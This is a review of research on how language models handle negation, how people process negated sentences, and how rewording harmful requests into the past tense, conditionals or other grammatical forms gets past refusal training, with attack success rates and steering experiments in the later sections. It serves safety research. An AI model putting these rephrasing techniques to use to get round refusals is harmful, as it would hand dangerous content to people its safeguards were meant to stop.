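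In both studies, models usually register negation, and errors occur when something outweighs it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to a separate shortcut in later layers that overrides a correct computation. Yoon and colleagues find the correction itself unreliable, because it can be too weak and can even promote the answer it should exclude. They also give a larger role to suppression of the original answer. When they doubled the effect of negation on the selected neurons in successful cases, the alternative gained on the original answer mainly because the original fell much further than the alternative did.

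Some of this disagreement may come from the questions. "Not a gas" leaves liquids and solids, which a model could plausibly learn to represent together, but "not the color of this pot" leaves no such natural group, so a model may have little to represent and give a default answer instead. The models also differed, since Zhou and colleagues used models without post-training and Yoon and colleagues used post-trained ones. Both mechanisms could exist in the same model. A model that gives the same answer with and without "not" may still have processed the word. This matters for refusal because a partial response to "not" might change some behaviors and leave others unchanged.

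### Whether odd questions inflate the failures

People rarely ask what color a pot is not. Someone asked this without context might assume the "not" was a slip and name the pot's actual color. Yoon and colleagues removed about 17% of their original pairs for problems of grammar or meaning, mostly because "never" can add an unwanted reference to time. But they told the AI judge that screened the questions to ignore whether the questions sounded natural, so the benchmark includes some such as "What is by no means the capital of India?"

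If a model treats "not" as a mistake, it probably does so most often when it is confident in the ordinary answer, so this explanation also fits the link between confidence and repetition. It fits the effect of favorite answers less well, because there is no obvious reason why a model would treat "not" as a mistake more often when the pot is red.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) provide better evidence on wording in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They gave 29 models short premises about what must, might or will probably happen, and asked whether a conclusion followed. Some questions used a negative adjective and others used "not" with the positive adjective. For example, given that a fern must be dead, the question could be "Is it incorrect that the fern is probably dead?" or "Is it not correct that the fern is probably dead?", and the researchers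 counted "no" as the right answer to both. Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% with the negative adjective and 33.6% with "not".

Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5% on questions worded "Is it not correct that...?" Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model seems to have consistently interpreted the question differently from the answer key. This wording often invites agreement, like "isn't it correct that...?", and someone who hears it that way says "yes" to mean that the statement is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 84.5% of these questions, compared with 23.5% of those using the negative adjective. It would have scored about 82% if the answer key had followed that reading. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, which probably accounts for much of the gap in the stronger models.

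Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because "Is it false that" has only one natural reading, yet average accuracy was 58% for questions beginning that way and 71% for those beginning "Is it true that". Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these results describe quick answers. Many of the models strongly favored either "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Only nine of the 29 beat chance both when "yes" was correct and when "no" was.

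A benchmark's wording affects how well its results apply to negated requests. "What should I never do to a houseplant?" is an ordinary question, and training data presumably includes many lists that answer it. Models should therefore answer it more reliably than "What is by no means the color of the pot?", so a 40% or 50% failure rate on the second kind of question probably overestimates the failure rate on the first.

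### Judging what someone should and should not do

Negated requests often contain "should". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested how that word interacts with negation. They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each with a proposal to agree or disagree with. One version said that someone should do something, and another said that they should not. Two longer versions added a goal and a condition, such as saving a daughter even if it meant robbing a store. The models answered each version 30 times.

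Elkins and Chun counted a response as endorsing the action if the model agreed that the person should do it or disagreed that the person should not. A model with a stable opinion would endorse the action at about the same rate in every version. Their Negation Sensitivity Index measures how far a model departs from this:

*NSI* = highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate

The index runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete reversal. Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, together endorsed the action 24% of the time in the "should" version and 77% in the "should not" version, which gives an index of 0.77 − 0.24 = 0.53. Across all four versions the index is 1.00 − 0.24 = 0.76, because the models endorsed the action 100% of the time in the longer negated version. That version changed more than the negation, so 0.76 doesn't measure the effect of "not" alone.

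A second calculation shows what kind of error the small models were making. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the rate at which a model agrees with "should" and *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate at which it agrees with "should not". If a model always accepts exactly one of the two, the rates add up to 1, so *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub> − 1 is zero. For the small open models, *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.24. They disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time, so *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.23, and

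0.24 + 0.23 − 1 = −0.53

Elkins and Chun give −0.54, calculated from unrounded rates. The models rejected both proposals about three-quarters of the time. Rejecting both would be consistent if the actions were optional, but human coders found that view in only one of the 198 responses they read.

Elkins and Chun interpret the negative value as negation blindness, since the models agreed with both proposals at about the same rate. A tendency to choose "disagree" would produce the same numbers, and the fixed preferences that Hasan and colleagues found make this a serious possibility. The commercial models averaged much closer to zero, at −0.08 for the American group and +0.16 for the Chinese group, but these averages can include large errors on single dilemmas. Asked whether a desperate father should rob a store, the American models rejected "should" 60% of the time and "should not" 98% of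 the time.

The first version of the study reported more alarming results. Hasan and colleagues cite it as finding that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under the more complex kind. For the revised version, two trained annotators read 198 responses, including the models' explanations, and judged what each response supported. Of the 102 responses that the original method had counted as endorsements, 39 were not, including 25 in which the explanation opposed the action.

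A model might disagree with "she should not leave the plant in the frost" and then explain that frost would kill it. The original method counts this as support for freezing the plant, although the model's view of frost is sensible and its mistake is in matching that view to "agree" or "disagree". In the human coding, adjusted to represent all the responses, genuine endorsement was 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the longer negated version. Under negation, it was about the same in all three groups of models, at 32% to 36%. The small open models contradicted themselves more often, with their choice and explanation conflicting in 32% of the coded responses, compared with 3% to 5% for the commercial groups.

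The revised study still finds that wording affects moral judgments, but the human coding leaves little support for the claim that "should not" made small models endorse the prohibited act. The models also had to choose before explaining, which probably produced some of the contradictions. Reasoning first seems to help, since the index was 0.20 for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 0.47 for the version without reasoning.

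Elkins and Chun stress that they tested opinions about what other people should do, not compliance with instructions. A model that misjudges "he should not rob the store" may still follow a developer's instruction not to give certain advice. Their results are even weaker evidence about refusal, because they did not test whether models would withhold information.

### What ignoring "not" would do to a refusal

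Poor reading of negation may not fully explain why negated requests get past refusal training. If a model completely ignored "not" and "never", its response to a negated request would depend on the words that remained. A model that reliably refuses to explain how to kill a houseplant would then also refuse to explain how not to kill one.

| Negated request | What the model would respond to | Likely response |
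|---|---|---|
| How do I not kill a houseplant? | How do I kill a houseplant? | A refusal |
| What should I never do to a houseplant? | What should I do to a houseplant? | Care advice |

In the first case the model over-refuses. In the second it gives ordinary care advice, which doesn't answer the question but reveals only what anyone asking about plant care would be told. Negation blindness alone therefore predicts mistaken refusals and off-target answers, but not that the model will reveal ways to kill the plant. A model that answers the second question with a list of damaging acts, labeled as things to avoid, has read the "never" correctly.

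Elkins and Chun suggest, but did not test, that models might learn to refuse by reacting to keywords without understanding how the words combine. Such a model would refuse the first request because it contains "kill" and answer the second because it contains nothing alarming. That could let harmful information through, but the cause would be the missing keyword, so a plain request that avoided the same words would also get through.

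A model that responds only partly to "not" could fail in a different way. Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both found models that registered the word without changing their answers. In a request such as "How do I not kill a houseplant?", the "not" might make the request seem protective enough to answer without changing what the answer contains. The model would then present ways to kill the plant as instructions instead of warnings. Neither study measured refusals, so this is only a hypothesis, but checking whether answers give instructions or warnings would help to test it.

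Training models to respond more strongly to "not", with a method like ALiT, would provide another test. This should reduce the problem if models give harmful information because they respond to "not" too weakly. But if they give it because they read negated requests correctly and treat them as requests for safety advice, the training should not help. It could even increase the amount of harmful information they give, by turning some mistaken refusals into accurate lists of what to avoid.

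## How denied content stays active in people and in models

A sentence has to name whatever it denies. Anyone who reads "The fern is not dead" has to process the word "dead" along with the "not". If the denied content stays active afterward, that could help explain why some language models register a negation and still give the answer it rules out. Psychologists have looked for this effect in people since the early 1970s, and several recent studies of models draw on their ideas.

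### Checking sentences against pictures

Clark and Chase (1972) timed people as they judged whether a sentence such as "star isn't above plus" correctly described a picture. People judged affirmative sentences fastest, according to Psychology Software Tools, which publishes a version of the experiment. Clark and Chase concluded that people turn both the sentence and the picture into simple statements and compare them in a series of steps that each take time.

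In *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships* (1978), MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews repeated the task with 70 students to test a later theory of the same kind. According to this theory, someone who reads "plus is not above star" stores "plus is above star" with a denial attached. The reader first compares the part without the denial with the picture, and starts the comparison again after each mismatch. The table gives average results for each sentence type, with an example for a picture that has the star on top.

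| Example | Type | Extra comparisons predicted | Time to judge the picture | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star is above plus | True | 0 | 773 ms | 7.0% |
| Plus is above star | False | 1 | 972 ms | 7.9% |
| Star is not above plus | False, negated | 4 | 1,195 ms | 9.8% |
| Plus is not above star | True, negated | 5 | 1,172 ms | 13.2% |

Each extra comparison added about 80 milliseconds. But the theory wrongly predicted that true negated sentences would take longest, an error MacLeod and colleagues traced to differences between people. The theory fitted 43 of the students well. Another 16 judged the picture just as quickly after a negated sentence as after an affirmative one. They had spent longer reading (2.6 seconds, against 1.7 for the larger group), apparently because they were working out what the picture should look like before they saw it. They had also scored higher on an earlier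 test of spatial ability.

Reading "not above" as "below" works because there are only two possible pictures. So although many people seem to deal with the denied statement separately, they don't have to.

### Brain responses that ignore "not"

A reaction time covers everything a person does before pressing a button, but recordings of electrical activity at the scalp can show what happens before the press. About 400 milliseconds after someone reads a word, the voltage dips. This dip, called the N400, is larger when the word is harder to process in its context.

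Fischler and colleagues (1983) had people judge sentences such as "a robin is a bird" and "a robin is not a tree". The word "tree" produced a larger N400 than "bird" both in affirmative sentences, where it makes the sentence false, and in negated ones, where it makes the sentence true. At this stage, the brain seemed to respond to how closely the two nouns are related, regardless of the "not".

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the test sentences were the problem. People normally deny things that someone might have believed, and no one is likely to believe that a robin is a tree. They compared informative denials, such as "with proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", with pointless ones, such as "bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". Separate raters had scored the true denials for naturalness on a five-point scale,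 and the informative ones averaged 3.9 while the pointless ones averaged 1.9.

In the 24 people with usable recordings, false words produced a larger N400 than true words when the denial was informative, just as they did in affirmative sentences. When the denial was pointless, true and false words produced similar responses. Readers can therefore take "not" into account almost immediately when the denial is informative. However, the new sentences also relied less on close word associations like the one between "robin" and "bird", and Nieuwland and Kuperberg accept that this may explain part of the difference from the earlier result.

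Later results are mixed. *Brain Inhibitory Mechanisms Are Involved in the Processing of Sentential Negation* describes an experiment in which sentences like "Zebras are not stripy" produced the same N400 pattern as false affirmative sentences. But the University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation* reports that "not" left the N400 unchanged even when people were guessing the meanings of invented words, a task in which it is useful to learn what a word does not mean. Informativeness helps in some experiments, but it doesn't reliably make the early response follow the meaning of the whole sentence.

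Extra time may also help people process negation. *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm* (2008) reports a test in which a picture followed each sentence. When the picture came soon after the sentence, negation affected only a brain response later than the N400. When the delay was 1.5 seconds, negation already affected the N400.

### Whether people represent the denied situation first

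Other experiments test how available the denied word is after the sentence. MacDonald and Just (1989) had people read "Every weekend, Mary bakes some bread but no cookies for the children" and then respond to a single word. People recognized and named "bread" faster than "cookies", so the denial apparently made "cookies" less available. A third experiment, which used words closely associated with the nouns, did not find this slowing.

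*The processing of negatives during discourse comprehension* raises the rival possibility that people respond faster to whatever is present in the described scene, whether or not it is negated. In this sentence's scene, there is bread but there are no cookies. A sentence such as "Mary threw out the dead fern but not the cactus" could separate the two explanations, because the negated plant, the cactus, is the one still in the house.

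The measurements may capture different moments, which could explain how denied content can dominate the early brain response and yet be slow to recognize. Giora (2007) reviews experiments in which people read "the door is not open". After about 750 to 1,500 milliseconds, the word "open" had lost its initial activation and fallen to its normal level or below.

Kaup and colleagues explain this by proposing that a reader first imagines the situation that the sentence denies, then turns to the actual one. After "the fern is not dead", the reader would briefly imagine a dead fern before a living one. In support, they found that people's responses to pictures fitted the denied situation 250 milliseconds after a sentence and the actual situation at longer delays.

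However, *The Post-verbal Effect of Negators in Mongolian Contradictory Negations* identifies a weakness in this evidence. The tests at the short delay used sentences such as "there was no eagle in the sky", which doesn't tell the reader where the eagle was. The tests at longer delays used sentences with only two possibilities, so denying one implied the other. The change could therefore come from the difference in sentences rather than the delay.

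The rival fusion account uses this distinction. As *Can We Prepare to Negate?* explains, people who read "the door is not open" may go straight to imagining a closed door, because closed is the only alternative. They need to imagine the denied situation only when the sentence leaves the actual one unclear, as in "the dress was not red". This account more easily explains the 16 students who prepared for the picture in advance.

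Two other kinds of evidence count against a compulsory first step. In *Looks at what isn't there*, researchers tracked where people looked on a blank screen as they processed negated sentences in Croatian, their first language, and in English, their second. People never looked more toward the denied situation than toward the actual one. *Do Not Resonate with Actions* reports a study that used magnetic stimulation to measure how readily the motor system responds while people read about actions. The study found no sign that people were simulating the denied action between 500 and 700 milliseconds after a negated sentence appeared, when they should have been according to the two-step account.

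The two-step account still has some support. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* describes an experiment in which people had to say whether a sentence had mentioned the objects in a picture, not whether the sentence was true. They still responded faster after false negated sentences than after true ones, as they would if they were comparing the denied situation with the picture. Overall, the evidence suggests that people often represent the denied situation, especially when it is unclear what to imagine instead, but can skip this step when the alternative is obvious.

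This matters for a question like "what should I never do to a houseplant?", because the answer is a list of denials that don't settle what the owner should do. "Never leave it in the frost" rules out one place but doesn't specify another, so even on the fusion account a reader would probably picture the plant in the frost.

### "Not good" is not quite "bad"

Negation can also leave part of the original meaning in place. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) showed phrases such as "really good" and "really not good" to 78 people, one word at a time. Participants moved a cursor along a scale, such as "bad" to "good", to show what each phrase meant, and the researchers recorded the cursor's whole path.

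For negated phrases, the cursor first moved toward the adjective itself, between 450 and 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. From 700 milliseconds it moved toward the opposite without reaching it, so people placed "not good" on the bad side of the scale but closer to the middle than "bad". In the first experiment, people got feedback on their ratings, which could have taught them where to put "not good". A second group of 55 people got no such feedback and showed the same pattern, though the cursor turned toward the opposite at 910 milliseconds.

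The researchers then recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 26 people. They trained a classifier to tell adjectives such as "bad" from adjectives such as "good" in affirmative phrases, and applied it to negated ones. If the brain represented "not bad" as "good", the classifier would have consistently misidentified the adjective. Instead, it identified the adjective more often than chance at several points between 130 and 550 milliseconds. A classifier trained on both kinds of phrase was less accurate for negated phrases between 130 and 190 milliseconds, which fits the idea that negation weakens a meaning without reversing it.

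The evidence for weakening in the brain thus comes from a 60-millisecond window, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The classifiers also couldn't distinguish the two kinds of adjective after about 560 milliseconds, even with all the phrases pooled. The cursor turned toward the opposite meaning later than that, so the brain recordings don't show what happened while people were settling on a final interpretation. The mouse tracking is stronger evidence that some of the original meaning survives.

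Adjectives on a scale also have a middle position, so a plant that is "not healthy" may only be a little dry. Many other words have no middle position, so a plant that is "not dead" is alive.

Denying something can make it harder to remember. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) found in four experiments that correctly rejecting a false detail led to more forgetting than correctly confirming a true one. For example, someone who saw a person drink white wine and answered "no" when asked if it was red could be more likely to forget that the person drank wine at all. Denied content is often active for a moment, but it may not stay active for long.

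### Suppressing a thought

The best-known claim that denial backfires comes from Wegner and colleagues (1987), who told people not to think about a white bear and found that trying to suppress the thought could make it more likely to return. Wegner later explained this with ironic process theory, which holds that to avoid a thought, a person must look for other things to think about and monitor whether the unwanted thought has come back. Monitoring keeps the thought available and takes less effort than finding distractions, so the thought is more likely to return when the person is tired or busy.

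A meta-analysis by Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) supports part of the popular claim that trying not to think about something makes people think about it more. In the pooled experiments, the thought came back more strongly after people stopped suppressing it, whether or not they had also been doing a demanding task. While they were still suppressing it, the thought intruded more than usual only if they had such a task, and people without one could generally keep it away for a while.

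Understanding a negated sentence is a different task from suppressing a thought. Someone trying not to think about frost fails as soon as they think about it, but someone reading "the fern is not in the frost" can think about frost and still understand the sentence. The two tasks may share some brain mechanisms. Zuanazzi and colleagues found that negated phrases increased a type of brain activity associated with holding back a response, and *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* proposes that the brain reuses its general inhibition systems to process negation. Even if the tasks do share mechanisms, white bear experiments don't test how well people understand negated sentences.

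A negative instruction such as "do not mention frost" is closer to thought suppression than a negated request is, although a language model only has to keep the word out of its output. All the model studies below tested negative instructions rather than negated requests.

### Telling a model not to use a word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often a model uses a word after an instruction to avoid it. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious single-word answer. A similar prompt would be "To keep a houseplant alive, give it light and ___", with "water" as the answer. The model answered each prompt with and without an instruction not to use the obvious word.

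Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the instruction, 40,000 in total, and fitted this formula for the probability *p* that an answer contains the forbidden word:

*p* = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 *P*<sub>0</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

If the model would never have used the word anyway, *P*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and

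*p* = σ(−2.95) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>2.95</sup>) ≈ 0.05

If it would always have used the word, *P*<sub>0</sub> = 1 and

*p* = σ(−0.19) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>0.19</sup>) ≈ 0.45

The instruction works more often than not even for the most obvious answers, cutting their use from 100% to about 45%. The formula describes averages well but predicts results for single prompts much less accurately, because they varied widely around the curve.

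A curve of this shape never reaches zero, so the 5% at *P*<sub>0</sub> = 0 can't show that the instruction put the word into the model's answers. Rana has more direct evidence from comparing the word's probability with and without the instruction. In 1,004 prompts, *P*<sub>0</sub> was below 0.2. For 62 of these, the model's most likely answer under the instruction contained the forbidden word, and the instruction had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. So naming a word in order to forbid it can lead a model to use it, although this was rare when the word was unlikely without the instruction.

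Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the most likely answer contained the forbidden word, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. In 40% of these failures, the instruction to avoid the word had lowered its probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the failure. In another 33%, the instruction had made little difference. It had raised the word's probability in the remaining 27%, compared with 13% of successes.

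Rana also tested whether attention could explain the failures. If the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "do not", the word might prime the model to produce it. This pattern occurred in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so it can't explain the difference between them. Rana's first version of the study did not report how often the proposed signs of failure occurred in successes, and Rana reran all the experiments for the corrected version.

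Successes and failures differed in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In failures, neurons in these layers promoted the forbidden word more strongly than in successes, and attention suppressed it less. When Rana replaced these layers' activations in successful cases with those from the same prompt without the instruction, the forbidden word became more likely again, which shows that these layers carry the instruction's effect. Zhou and colleagues also found that late layers promoted the wrong answer, but they attributed this to attention. They studied other models on a different task, so the two results do not directly conflict, but they do not provide a single explanation of where negation fails.

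### White bears in language models

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested Wegner's idea on nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to models with 20 billion parameters. Each of their 5,000 prompts contained a topic and an instruction not to mention a particular word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler text. They measured the probability of the forbidden word after the filler. They report that the instruction made the word more likely in most of the models, an effect they call ironic rebound. The effect was usually strongest when the filler was about the topic and weakest when it repeated earlier material. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

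The way they calculated rebound makes this conclusion much weaker than it sounds. They compared the word's probability after a given amount of filler with its average probability after the longest filler:

rebound = log₂ *p*(word after this filler) − average log₂ *p*(word after the longest filler)

A rebound of 1 means the word is twice as probable right after the instruction as after the longest filler. Suppose a model writing about houseplants has just read "do not mention ferns". The probability of "fern" is 1 in 1,000, and after the longest filler it is 1 in 8,000, so the rebound is log₂ 8 = 3. The rebound would still be 3 if the probability without any instruction were 1 in 500, even though the instruction would then have halved the probability.

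Models are generally more likely to repeat a word that appeared recently, so the word's probability could fall as the filler gets longer even if the model followed the instruction perfectly. Mann and colleagues also ran the prompts without the instruction and defined a score for that comparison, but their main results on rebound use the longest filler as the baseline. Those results show that a model is more likely to produce a word named recently than one named much earlier, but they don't establish that "do not" made the word more likely.

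The comparison with mental load is also loose, because filler text between the instruction and the answer is closer to a delay than to a second task. A demanding task makes suppression harder for people while it lasts, but rebound in the models generally fell to half its peak while the filler was still short. Rebound is defined so that it returns to about zero at the longest filler.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used a better comparison. They gave Llama 3.1-8B prompts on 17 concepts in several versions, which asked the model to include the concept, told it not to mention the concept, or left it out entirely. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that test what a model's internal activations encode, to detect each concept. In Wegner's strongest form, the theory predicts that a forbidden concept will be easier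 to detect than one the model is supposed to write about. They generally found this order instead:

requested > forbidden ≫ absent

A similar test on two more models, with prompts that forbade a description of the concept instead of its name, gave the same order. A forbidden concept is therefore much easier to detect than one the prompt never mentions, but harder to detect than one the prompt asks for. This is hardly surprising, since the probes read activations from a prompt that contains the concept. At the final token, the difference between forbidden and absent concepts peaked in the first few layers and then shrank.

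When told not to mention a concept, models also gave answers that were, on average, slightly closer in meaning to it than answers to prompts that never mentioned it. For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Ramnauth and Scassellati note that they have not shown that the detectable concept causes this effect.

### Limits of the comparison with people

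Naming something can make it more available to both people and models, even when it is negated, but the processes are probably quite different. A person hears a sentence once and then works from memory, so denied content can fade within a second or two. A model can draw on the whole prompt, including the forbidden word, every time it predicts a token. A model's layers are also not equivalent to moments in human reading, although studies of both describe early and late stages. Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress an answer, whereas people are thought to use it to decide what to exclude.

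None of these experiments tested whether a model will disclose harmful content. Most of the forbidden words were ordinary. Ramnauth and Scassellati did use some sensitive concepts, such as weapons and fraud, but they measured traces of the concept and didn't ask for dangerous information. Avoiding one word is also a much narrower task than withholding information, which a model may be able to express in many different words.

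Priming also doesn't explain well why negated requests get past refusal training. "What should I never do to a houseplant?" names no damaging act, so the prompt has no forbidden content to become active, and the model has to supply it. "How do I not kill a houseplant?" does name the harm, but if "kill" stays active, the model should be more likely to refuse, as it would be if it ignored the "not". Persistent activation could help a request get harmful content only if it affected what the model writes more than whether it refuses, and testing that requires measuring the two effects separately.

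## Refusal when only the grammar of a request changes

A model can refuse one wording of a request and answer another even when neither contains a negation. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) compares 100 harmful requests from JBB-Behaviors, a public test set, with versions rewritten as questions about the past. The change is like going from "How do I kill a houseplant?" to "How did people use to kill houseplants?" GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests. When each request was tried 20 times in the past tense, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer at least once for 88% of the requests.

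The extra attempts explain only part of the rise, because a single past-tense question succeeded 57% of the time. If every request had that chance, 20 independent tries would almost never all fail, so GPT-4o must have been much more likely to refuse some requests than others. In most of the models tested, the past tense worked on nearly all requests about hacking and fraud. It worked less well for harassment and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain conspicuous words that trigger a refusal in any tense.

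The 88% also depends on the grader, which was GPT-4. The rate was 65% with Llama 3 70B as the grader and 73% with a simple rule-based check. Such disagreements are common enough that the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not always reproduce published attack success rates.

Questions about the future were less effective than questions about the past. With 20 attempts, they succeeded for 61% of requests to GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded for only 5%, compared with 53% for the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that refusal training may have included more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may have treated history as less dangerous.

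OpenAI's early reasoning models provide some evidence for the second explanation. Putting requests in the past tense succeeded for 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, again with 20 attempts. Summaries of the models' reasoning showed that they often noted a request might be harmful and then answered because it was about the past. However, their answers tended to be less specific than those of other models, and some would have been little use to an attacker.

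### Training a model to refuse the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests. They mixed these refusals with ordinary conversations in different proportions and tested each resulting model on the other 50 requests.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Attack success rate, past tense, 20 attempts | Over-refusal |
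|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

After training on past-tense requests, the models also refused past-tense requests that were not in the training data. But stopping every attack meant refusing at least 22% of the harmless requests. The true rate of over-refusal could be higher, because the harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors are commands. The over-refusal test did not include honest questions about history, which a model trained this way seems most likely to refuse by mistake.

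### Retests on newer models

GPT-4o is now a weak model to judge by. On a set of other jailbreaks, *aiXamine* (2026) scores its robustness at 51 out of 100, compared with 90 for GPT-5 and 98 for Claude 4.5.

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) retested the effect of tense on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 requests about harms relevant to Nigeria, including fraud and exam cheating, and put each one in several tenses in both English and Hausa. The table shows how often a single attempt in English got an unsafe answer.

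| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 83% | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 85% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 92% | 58% |

As in the earlier study, the past tense was the least safe. The future tense was the safest, whereas in the earlier study future-tense requests had drawn harmful answers far more often than direct ones. The models gave unsafe answers to many of the present-tense requests, while GPT-4o had refused nearly all of the direct requests in JBB-Behaviors. Developers may train models to refuse questions about exam cheating less firmly than questions about weapons. The past-tense versions also asked what other people had done instead of how to do it, so more than the tense changed. Tense still mattered for closed models in late 2025, but these results do not show how much it matters for requests that the models normally refuse.

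Wording beyond the verb seems to matter. In *PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of multimodal models, changing only the verb was much less effective than rewording the whole request.

Models released in 2026 probably vary a great deal. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not test the effect of grammar separately, so the results don't show whether the last two models respond the same way when only the tense of a request changes.

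### Eight forms of the same request

A past-tense question differs from a command in two ways, because it is a question and because it is about the past. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated the two. They took the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors, all of which are commands, and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other grammatical forms:

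- questions in the present, past and future tense
- a question in the passive voice
- a statement
- a conditional, which treats the act as hypothetical
- a nominalized version, which replaces the main verb with a noun ("the killing of a houseplant")

The tests covered 16 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, two sizes from each of eight families. Each request was tried ten times on each model, and the attack counted as successful if any answer was harmful. Conditional requests had the highest success rate on every model. The gap between conditionals and commands ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 points for Apertus 8B. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the larger model had the bigger gap in three families.

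Allowing ten attempts makes these gaps wider than they would be with one. For Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model that Klerings and colleagues studied in more detail, the gap was 24 points with one attempt and 60 with ten. The grading probably did not exaggerate the problem. The automated judge agreed with human annotators on 110 of 120 responses, and in nine of the ten disagreements it had wrongly labeled a harmful answer as a refusal.

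The conditional result is evidence against one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanations for their future-tense result, which is that refusal training contained many hypothetical requests. If it did, models should refuse conditional requests reliably, but these models refused them least reliably.

Not every grammatical change has an effect. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared requests for permission ("May I...?") with statements of intent ("I will...") in five models and found no significant difference in safety. Neither form is a command, so the result is consistent with models treating commands differently from other phrasings.

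### Whether the models still recognized the harm

Klerings and colleagues wanted to know whether the models failed to recognize harm in an unfamiliar form, or recognized it and answered anyway. They averaged each model's internal activations over all the words in a request. From some of the commands, they calculated a typical harmful pattern and a typical harmless one. Their probe then scored each new request by which pattern its activations *h* resembled more:

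score = similarity(*h*, harmful pattern) − similarity(*h*, harmless pattern)

A positive score meant "harmful". The probe was trained only on commands, but it was about 70% accurate on new commands and about as accurate on the other seven forms. Klerings and colleagues concluded that the models detected harm equally well in every form, and that their failures to refuse must have another cause.

This is weak support for that conclusion. Guessing would be right half the time, so the probe captured only part of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The models themselves did better. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 99% of the harmful commands and 35% of the harmless ones. Treating each refusal as a judgment that the request is harmful gives an accuracy of

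(99% + 65%) / 2 = 82%

The same calculation gives 87% for Apertus 8B and 90% for Gemma 2 9B. These models must have used information about commands that the probe did not detect. That information might be missing or weaker for conditionals, even if the probe is equally accurate on commands and conditionals.

An average also doesn't show which requests the probe got wrong. A probe that misses 30 of 100 harmful requests could miss every one that the model goes on to answer. A better test would check whether the probe recognizes harm in the requests the model fails to refuse. Stronger probes are possible, at least on easier material. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), harmful requests averaged 0.98 on a harm probe, while harmless ones that sounded alarming averaged 0.23.

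### Steering an "imperative" feature

Klerings and colleagues next looked inside Gemma 2 2B for the cause of the failures, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, some of them interpretable. They searched the early layers for features that were more active in commands than in conditionals and that would strengthen the model's refusal direction if boosted. The feature they studied most closely had an automatically generated label describing imperative verbs and expressions related to commands.

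They then boosted this feature in 97 harmful requests that the model had answered, none of them commands. The model refused all 97. As a control, they boosted three randomly chosen features by the same relative amounts, and the model refused an average of 18% of the requests. Some requests were evidently so close to the refusal threshold that almost any disturbance could trigger a refusal, but the chosen feature had a much stronger effect.

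Weakening the feature had less effect. The model stopped refusing 23 of the 100 harmful commands, and only eight of its answers were harmful. Grammar can therefore be only part of what makes the model refuse.

Boosting the feature also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, depending on the form. Klerings and colleagues argue that refusal requires both a command and some sign of harm, and that harmless requests switched to refusal less often because the sign of harm was weaker. The harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors were written to resemble harmful ones, which fits this reading. Three other models also refused almost none of 60 ordinary commands, so a command alone doesn't trigger refusal. But a feature that simply pushed the model toward refusal would produce the same results, because harmful requests start closer to the threshold for refusal.

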